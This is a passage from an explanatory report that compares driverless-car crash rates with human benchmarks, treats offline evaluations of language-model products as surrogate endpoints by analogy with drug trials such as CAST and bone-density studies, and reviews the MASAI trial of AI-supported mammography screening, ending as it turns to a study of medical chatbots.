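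*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) documents further ways to misread the same files on automated driving systems (ADS). Waymo records the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise, a former competitor, recorded a remote operator. Selecting crashes with no operator therefore yields 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tows can also mislead, because a fleet operator tows a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is light. The automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. When any tow counts as a sign of severity, crashes while reversing appear 10.3 times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no such crashes remained.

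The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of these, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore blame and consider only the contact. Jang therefore relied on the recorded points of contact to identify the striking vehicle.

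### Crash rates against human drivers

A fair comparison of automated and human driving needs the same kinds of crash for both and human miles driven in similar places, which researchers call exposure matching. The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in 2025 by researchers including Waymo staff and Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, recommends that such studies align the outcome, geography, road type and operating conditions. It also recommends using crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In its example, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both are ahead by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

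Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Time of day also affects crash rates, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for it.

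Crash rates for automated and human-driven vehicles must also use the same unit to be comparable. A fleet operator counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, but a crash between two human drivers counts as one crash. In 2022, US drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares its rate of 1.67 incidents per million automated miles with a human rate of about 2.1 crashes. It warns that the two rates count different kinds of event, but the human rate also counts crashes rather than vehicles, which makes human drivers look better than they should in this comparison.

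The table below compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. The first three rows are Waymo's figures through June 2026. The fourth is from Teoh and colleagues and covers 2021 to 2024. The last two are from an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

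| Outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Crash worth reporting to the police | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
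| Claim for property damage | 25.3 million | | | −88% |
| Claim for bodily injury | 25.3 million | | | −92% |

The results agree across different outcomes and different records of human driving, which is good evidence of convergent validity. The insurance study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The 68% reduction has a confidence interval of 60% to 75%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

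The estimated reduction in crashes depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, and theirs is 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report, which explains a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense districts where it drives, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The two benchmarks also cover different periods. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would still be about 47% below the lower benchmark.

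In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. It calculated this figure by subtracting its own injury crashes from the number predicted by the benchmark, counting one injured person per crash. The figure also depends on the correction for unreported crashes, without which it would be about 510.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the police-reportable group, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity between automated and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its airbags fire even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the benefit.

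The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the average driver a legitimate comparison, but point out that a crash rate below the average driver's does not by itself make a deployment safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Deaths, and the operator's own data

The most serious outcome is still out of reach. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three, described in the section on AI agents, to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

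3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, an automated fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Waymo's total of 271 million miles exceeds that distance and is close to the longer one calculated from an earlier, lower death rate. But the calculation assumes no deaths and one unchanging system, whereas Waymo's miles cover many versions of its software. The national rate also covers every kind of road, and Waymo has driven few miles on freeways.

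Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. Human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the data of Teoh and colleagues, so a fleet with an average record would be in about six over 271 million miles. Waymo's fleet would have to be in no more than one to show a clear improvement, because an average fleet would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Among human drivers, crashes with a serious injury or death are about ten times as common as fatal crashes alone, so a difference in their rate is easier to detect. Waymo's cars were in about 3 of these crashes, compared with 58 for the benchmark. Serious injury is therefore a promising surrogate for death, although less serious events did not always track fatal ones in the airline data.

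A common objection to all these figures is that they come from the company with the most to gain. Waymo reports its own mileage, files its own crash reports and helped write the checklist researchers use to judge such studies. Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because the operator has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result. They want open methods and independent replication, but they don't think outsiders should disregard operators' analyses.

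Waymo had limited room to shape the result. Federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it publishes its crash list and mileage for download. Teoh and colleagues chose which crashes to count and built their own benchmark, though they had to use Waymo's mileage. The 68% reduction would disappear if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. An error of that size seems unlikely for a fleet that keeps electronic records, and fraud on that scale would be hard to hide.

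Jang's study compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have without using mileage, so it can't show that crashes are rarer overall. Compared with human crashes, a much smaller share of driverless crashes involved one vehicle turning across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share) or a single vehicle (0.19 to 0.56 times). In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. Among human drivers the two are equally common, since every such crash has one of each. This ratio uses the number of times a car is struck as a stand-in for its time on the road. It would make automated cars look safer than they are if they caused rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in the data. The results agree with Waymo's own breakdown, in which single-vehicle injury crashes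 fell by 97% and rear-end injury crashes by 48%.

These checks support the finding only for Waymo. Other companies must report crashes but don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving.

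## Offline tests of language models and surrogate endpoints in drug trials

An engineer who changes a self-driving system and halves its near-collisions still needs to know whether the change also reduces crashes. Drug researchers have worked on similar questions since the 1980s. A drug trial measures one or more outcomes, called endpoints. The endpoint that matters to patients may take years to appear, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes.

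When developers edit a language model's instructions or swap in a newer model, they run the new version on a stored set of tasks, called an offline test or "eval", and compare its score with the old version's. If the score rises, they may release the new version without measuring its effect on users. The offline score then stands in for that effect, like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, and developers can check it with the methods that medicine uses.

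### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs can suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would also prevent deaths.

According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried up to three drugs. Only the 1,727 patients (75%) whose extra beats a drug had suppressed went on to the main trial, in which researchers randomly assigned them to that drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment. Judged by the surrogate, the drugs had therefore worked in every patient in the comparison. The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when they found that patients on them were dying more often. The final report on those two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression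 Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients and an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The extra beats were a risk factor and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also harmed patients in some other way that the researchers could not identify. The two groups had similar numbers of fainting episodes, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal events, so a researcher who had chosen one of these more serious events as the surrogate would also have missed the danger.

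### Prentice's definition

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), published in the year of CAST's first results. Under this definition, which he called "rather restrictive", a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint.

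To apply the definition, researchers check four conditions. The treatment must affect the surrogate, it must affect the true endpoint, and the surrogate must be associated with the true endpoint. Finally, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

For blood pressure, this means that once we know a patient's reading, also knowing whether they took the drug doesn't help us predict their risk of a stroke.

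The last condition is too strict for most real treatments. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 4% to 3%, and lower blood pressure accounts for 0.8 points of that reduction. Blood pressure would be a very good guide to the drug's benefit, but it would fail the condition because it doesn't account for the other 0.2 points. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) that the condition rules out any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, and any effect through an unmeasured variable.

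The definition is also hard to verify. Researchers have to show that no effect of the treatment remains after they account for the surrogate, and a small trial may fail to detect an effect that does remain. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* identifies this lack of statistical power as a main obstacle. Randomization doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the drug and placebo groups alike only at the start, and patients who reach a blood pressure of 130 on the drug may differ from those who reach 130 without it. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about whether any measurement could be a good surrogate.

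### Associations across patients and across trials

Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs extended Prentice's work in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (1998), and the approach that developed from it relies on two associations. The individual-level association is between a patient's surrogate value and that patient's outcome. The trial-level association is between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Researchers can estimate the first from a single trial, but they usually need many trials to estimate the second because each trial supplies only one pair of effects.

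An association between a surrogate and an outcome among individual patients is not enough to validate the surrogate. Extra heartbeats predicted death among patients, but in CAST, suppressing them with encainide or flecainide increased deaths. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted scale for ranking evidence about surrogates, used by agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for. Biological plausibility ranks lowest, followed by individual-level association and then trial-level association.

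A surrogate that is valid for one disease may also be poor for another. Cancer researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's disease gets worse or the patient dies. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), by the US think tank Institute for Progress, reports that a treatment's effect on this measure predicts its effect on overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. Regulators approved the drug bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew the approval after later studies found no effect on overall survival.

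An AI model's predictions can be accurate and still make a poor surrogate endpoint. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Such a model may be very accurate for untreated patients, but its score can stand in for a drug's benefit only if the drug works through something that appears in the recording.

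### Bone density and the surrogate threshold effect

To measure the trial-level association, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. They then fit a line:

effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on surrogate + error.

The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. An R² of 1 means that every trial lies exactly on the line.

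Bone density, a surrogate for fractures, has some of the best evidence of this kind. In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (bone mineral density), Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) pooled the records of 122,235 people in 22 placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip density increased on the drug than on the placebo, and how much the drug reduced the risk of fractures. They then related the two in a regression that gave more weight to trials with more precise fracture results.

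| Fractures | Density measured after | Trials | R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 12 months | 17 | 0.59 (0.19–0.75) | 0.84% |
| Spine | 24 months | 14 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 12 months | 18 | 0.27 (0.00–0.54) | 1.76% |
| Hip | 24 months | 14 | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |

The last column gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) introduced it in *Surrogate threshold effect* because researchers can't tell from an R² what to conclude about a new drug. To find it, researchers draw a 95% prediction interval around the line, the range in which the result of a new trial should fall 95% of the time. The threshold is the point at which this interval stops including "no effect". A drug that raises hip density by 2 percentage points more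 than placebo over 24 months exceeds the threshold for spine fractures, so the line predicts that it will prevent them. The same gain is below the threshold for hip fractures, so researchers can't predict from it that the drug will prevent those.

The threshold depends on how closely the trials follow the line, how steep the line is and how many trials there are. It is also an estimate, and *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) gives the 1.43% figure a 95% interval of 0.31% to 2.46%. The thresholds are lower at 12 months because density has risen less by then, not because the shorter measurement is better. The R² values at 12 months are also lower.

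The FDA (2025), which regulates drugs in the United States, announced on December 19 that it had qualified hip bone density as a validated surrogate endpoint, which companies can now use instead of fractures in the large trials that precede approval. The qualification covers the percentage change in total hip bone density at 24 months in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. According to the Institute for Progress's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a trial with fractures as its endpoint typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, while one with bone density may need 500 to 1,000. All the data existed when the project started in 2013, but dozens of companies and research groups held them, and gathering them took years.

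Two cases limit what regulators can infer from bone density. Fluoride raised density without reducing fractures because it changed the chemistry of bone and made it more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone, and Vilaca, Lui and colleagues found similar relationships between density and fractures whether they included all the drugs or only those that slow the breakdown. Dean and colleagues point out that bisphosphonates, which the analysis covered, raise density but increase the risk of a rare kind of fracture. A surrogate validated for a drug's main benefit may therefore not reveal an uncommon harm.

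Most surrogates have much weaker support. A review cited by the Institute for Progress examined 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis that linked treatment effects on the marker to effects on patients, and only three had consistently strong associations. The FDA accepts surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, on condition that the company runs a confirmatory trial. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The company later withdrew the drug.

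### Five releases of a chatbot

The same regression works for software releases. Suppose a company has released five versions of a customer-support chatbot. Each version solved a larger share of offline tasks than the one before, and after each release the company measured the change in the share of customers whose problem was solved. All figures are in percentage points.

| Offline gain | Live gain | Live gain predicted by the line | 95% prediction interval |
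|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −2.6 to 2.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.17 | −2.0 to 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.6 to 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.83 | −1.3 to 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.16 | −1.2 to 3.6 |

The average offline gain is 3 and the average live gain is 0.5. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 3.3, the squared deviations of the offline gains to 10, and those of the live gains to 2.16. The slope is therefore 3.3 ÷ 10 = 0.33, and

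R² = 3.3² ÷ (10 × 2.16) ≈ 0.50.

An R² of 0.50 may sound respectable, since the offline test accounts for half the variation in live gains. But the line misses the five points by enough to leave a residual standard deviation *s* of about 0.60. The prediction interval for a new release with offline gain *x* is

−0.49 + 0.33*x* ± 3.18 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5 + (*x* − 3)²/10),

where 3.18 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with only five points. The interval includes zero at every gain in the table. Larger gains don't help, because beyond a gain of about 5.3 the lower limit falls again as the uncertainty about the slope grows. No surrogate threshold effect exists, so on this evidence the company cannot infer from any offline gain that customers will benefit.

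More releases could lower the threshold. If 50 releases followed exactly the same pattern, it would be about 4.4, though R² would still be 0.50. Even with an unlimited number of releases, the threshold would not fall below about 4.2, because the live effects of individual releases would still be scattered around the line. A developer who reports only R² therefore omits the threshold, which a release decision depends on.

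### System changes as trials

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) develops this approach for language-model products. Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify treats every change to a system as a trial. The change in the offline score is the effect on the surrogate, and the effect on the true endpoint comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. The paper's running example is also a support chatbot. A language model judges offline whether each reply solves the customer's problem under company policy. The live outcome is whether the problem stays solved for seven days without help from a human.

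Developers usually validate offline tests by checking that the automated judge agrees with human graders, or that a benchmark ranks models in the same order as people do. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the score also helps users.

Schultzberg also proves that neither Prentice's condition nor the trial-level association implies the other. In one constructed case, each change raises quality by one or two points and affects users only through quality, as Prentice requires. But higher quality helps users for a random half of the changes and harms them for the other half, so the developer can't tell from the size of the offline gain whether a change is good. In a second case, every change moves offline quality and the live outcome by the same amount, so the offline gain predicts the live effect perfectly. Prentice's condition still fails, because the quality score for any one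 user is noisy and doesn't capture the whole effect.

From the relationship in past changes, Schultzberg derives a rule for new ones. The developer releases a change if the probability that it has no live benefit, or does harm, is at most a chosen level such as 10%. If the probability that it helps is at most 10%, the developer drops it. Anything in between goes to an A/B test. In the running example, the average change gains 0.5 points offline and 0.05 points live, and the predicted live gain is

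0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5).

The true live gains vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. The risk is 10% when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277, which corresponds to an offline gain of 2.94 points. Schultzberg calls this boundary the surrogate threshold effect, a term from Burzykowski and Buyse, although it limits the risk of a wrong decision instead of requiring a statistically significant prediction.

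The strength of the relationship determines how much live testing the rule saves:

| True R² | Offline gain needed | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test | Released changes with no live benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

The error rates in the last column are below 10% because the risk is 10% at the boundary and lower for larger gains. Even with an R² of 0.9, higher than bone density achieves for any fracture type, more than half of the changes would need a live test.

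### Noise, biased judges and mixed records

These figures assume that the developer knows the true relationship. In practice, both gains are noisy estimates, so the classical formula for two noisy metrics applies. In its squared form, it is

observed R² = true R² × repeatability of offline gains × repeatability of live gains.

In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6 and the repeatabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a developer who correlates the recorded gains will find an R² of 0.24. The developer knows the size of the noise from the number of tasks and users in each test, and can subtract it. The observed variance is 0.18 for the live gains, of which 0.09 is noise, and 5 for the offline gains, of which 1 is noise. Their covariance is 0.465, which needs no correction if the errors are independent. The corrected R² is 0.465² ÷ (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

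Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes to check the correction. With a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both gains, the uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones 0.53. Individual estimates were still typically off by about 0.17. The correction fails if the errors in the two gains are correlated, for example because the developer scores the same conversations on both measures. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, a true R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.86, which would lead the developer to release too many changes.

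The rule also needs a long record of past changes. In simulations with a 5% limit on bad releases, the average rate stayed below the limit with records of only 100 changes, but 20% of those records produced a rule that exceeded it. With records of 400 changes, 6% did. Few products have a record of 400 comparable changes, each with its own A/B test.

An automated judge that is equally inaccurate for the old and new versions only shrinks the offline gain, but one that is less accurate for the new version can turn the gain into an apparent loss. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good replies from the old version and 87% from the new one, perhaps because it favors the old version's style, and wrongly accepts 5% of bad replies from either. If the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%, the judge will report a fall of 0.25 points. Adding more test tasks only makes this wrong answer more precise.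 To detect the bias, the developer needs human graders to check replies from both versions.

The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. In one simulation, the offline test predicted live gains well for edits to the model's instructions (an R² of 0.72) but hardly at all for replacements of the model (0.02). When the two kinds of change were pooled, the R² was 0.27. A rule fitted to the pooled record and applied to model replacements led to bad releases 10.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Drug researchers had the same problem with fluoride, which raised bone density through a different mechanism from the other drugs.

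Once a developer uses the rule to release high-scoring changes without an A/B test, nobody measures their live effects, so the offline score can stop predicting those effects without anyone noticing. Schultzberg simulated a developer whose changes begin to raise the offline score without helping users, as happens when people optimize for a test. The share of bad releases rose to 31%, although the rule was meant to keep it to at most 10%. Monitoring the A/B tests that the developer still ran detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations. When the developer also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that the rule would have released, monitoring detected it in 96%.

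### The evidence from headlines

Only one part of the study uses real data. Upworthy, a US media site, used to show different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and count the clicks. Schultzberg excluded tests with faulty randomization or too few readers, which left 183, each with one headline change. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated every headline five times from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The change in this rating was the offline gain, and the change in the share of readers who clicked was the live gain.

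Both measurements were fairly precise, with repeatabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. A release required an offline gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain is 100, so under the rule every headline went to an A/B test. Schultzberg also divided the headlines by type of change. R² reached 0.15 for one type, but with 9 to 27 headlines in each group, none of the relationships was distinguishable from zero.

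The result is only limited evidence against offline tests. A headline that hides the point of the story can attract more clicks than a clear one, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. Schultzberg deliberately chose this mismatch to show that a precise score can be useless for a decision. The experiment also did not test a change to a language-model product, because the model only rated the headlines. It does show that the rule works as a safeguard by preventing action when the surrogate is poor. It is still unknown whether offline scores predict live results for real changes to chatbots. The simulations cannot answer this because Schultzberg chose the relationships in them. Schultzberg cites 2026 work by Gupta and colleagues that has begun to compare offline gains with business results for customer-support agents.

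### Rare harms as the live outcome

Schultzberg's live outcomes, such as engagement, revenue and the share of problems solved, do not measure safety. The method could in principle use a safety outcome, such as the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but every step is harder when the outcome is rare.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, and a developer runs an A/B test with a million conversations for each version. Each version produces about 100 harmful answers, and chance alone makes the difference between them vary by about √200 ≈ 14, or 14% of the rate. If real changes typically raise or lower the rate by 10%, the repeatability of the live results is 10² ÷ (10² + 14²) ≈ 0.33, so even a perfect offline test would show an R² of only about 0.33 before correction. Schultzberg simulated this level of noise in both gains, with a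 true R² of 0.5 and 200 past changes, and the corrected estimates were typically wrong by 0.28. If the harm occurs once in a million conversations, the same test yields about one case per version, and the live results are almost pure noise.

The rule also limits only how often a released change does harm, not how much harm it does. A change that makes dangerous answers 1% more common counts the same as one that makes them ten times as common. The statistical model behind the rule treats very large effects as extremely unlikely. When Schultzberg instead simulated one change in five coming from a separate group with a weaker link between offline and live gains, 26% of released changes had no benefit, although the rule was meant to keep that share to at most 10%. The estimate of R² was nearly correct, so it did not reveal the problem. Safety failures may well follow such a pattern, with many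 harmless changes and a few that break something.

Sending doubtful changes to an A/B test is a sensible fallback when the worst result is a fall in engagement. For a dangerous capability, however, the test itself exposes real users to a version that may be unsafe. Drug trials limit the same risk by starting with small groups, expanding in phases and stopping early if patients are harmed, as the CAST researchers did with encainide and flecainide. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), a position paper, proposes a staged evaluation modeled on these phases, arguing that even a well-designed benchmark cannot close certain gaps between testing and real use.

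## Test accuracy of medical AI and outcomes for patients

Some medical AI tools that did well in accuracy tests have also been studied in randomized trials, so their test scores can be compared with the results when people use them. In one trial, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms (X-rays used to screen for breast cancer) did about as well as radiologists without it and needed far fewer readings. In another, people who asked chatbots about medical symptoms did no better than people without chatbots, although the same chatbots had identified 95% of the conditions on their own.

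### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden offers women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a procedure using Transpara, an AI system that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads mammograms that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The radiologists see the score, and for scores of 8 and above Transpara also marks suspicious areas. A radiologist always decides whether to call a woman back for more tests.

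Transpara had done well on old mammograms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites studies in which it gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It also gave its top score to 45% of the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found only after a clear screening result.

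An interim analysis of the MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography screening covered 80,033 women. AI-supported reading found 244 cancers, against 203 with standard double reading, and took 44% fewer readings. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group.

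### Why detecting more cancers is not enough

A higher detection rate does not show that women benefit. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and diagnosing one of these, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 41 extra cancers in the interim analysis, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never become dangerous.

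Earlier technology also gives reason for caution. One study found that clinics detected 34% more in situ cancers after introducing an older generation of computer aids, but no more invasive ones. The aids also increased false alarms. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than standard mammography, but Lång and colleagues note that it has not convincingly reduced the number diagnosed between screenings.

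Those later cancers, called interval cancers, are a better check. They include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared after the mammogram, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If a new procedure finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should surface later. Overdiagnosis can't reduce the number of interval cancers, because an overdiagnosed cancer would never have surfaced. *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* reviews earlier studies, most of them in breast screening, that used interval cancers to judge a change in screening.

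*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, about 53,000 in each group. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from its published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
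| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity, unlike the number of interval cancers, rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%, so about 4.6 of the 6.7 points of improvement come from extra detections alone. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* makes a similar objection to another measure, the share of cancers that are at an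 advanced stage when found. Overdiagnosis inflates the total number of cancers, so the advanced share falls even if no woman is better off.

### What the trial was designed to show

The main attraction of the AI procedure is that it saves radiologists' time, so the researchers designed the trial to show that it was not much worse than double reading. They set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI procedure passed narrowly.

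The trial did not confirm its secondary hypothesis, that AI would reduce interval cancers. The observed 12% reduction amounts to about 11 women out of 53,000, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12% would need roughly 1.2 million women. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 20 millimeters (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

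The reduction is modest compared with the 45% of interval cancers that Transpara gave its top score in earlier tests on old mammograms. A top score only sends the mammogram to two radiologists, who still have to find the cancer. In the interim analysis, 2,875 women had the top score. The radiologists called back 416 of them and found cancer in 208, or one in 14 of the women with that score. The accuracy of the whole procedure therefore depends on the radiologists as well as on the software's accuracy on stored images.

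Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but only about 11 fewer were found in the AI group afterwards. Chance aside, the remaining 65 or so must be a mixture of cancers that would have been found later and cancers that would never have caused trouble. The next round of screening should help to separate them. If AI mostly found real threats earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, the trial covers only one round.

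Nobody has yet measured whether the AI procedure prevents deaths, and the interval cancer rate is a surrogate for them. According to *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark*, a low interval cancer rate, like a high detection rate, was one of the predictors of a later fall in breast cancer deaths in randomized trials. Those trials tested screening itself, so the relationship may not hold for a change in how radiologists read the images. The Danish programs also show that other factors, such as attendance, affect deaths. Copenhagen had fewer interval cancers than the island of Funen, and deaths fell further among the women it screened. But a larger share of women attended in Funen, and deaths fell by about the same amount in the two places among all the women the programs targeted.

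In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness and used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Software also changes faster than trials finish. Lång and colleagues therefore planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This is much cheaper than a new trial, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

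### Chatbots and the people who use them

Health authorities worldwide are considering whether chatbots could be the first point of contact for patients, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this might work in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

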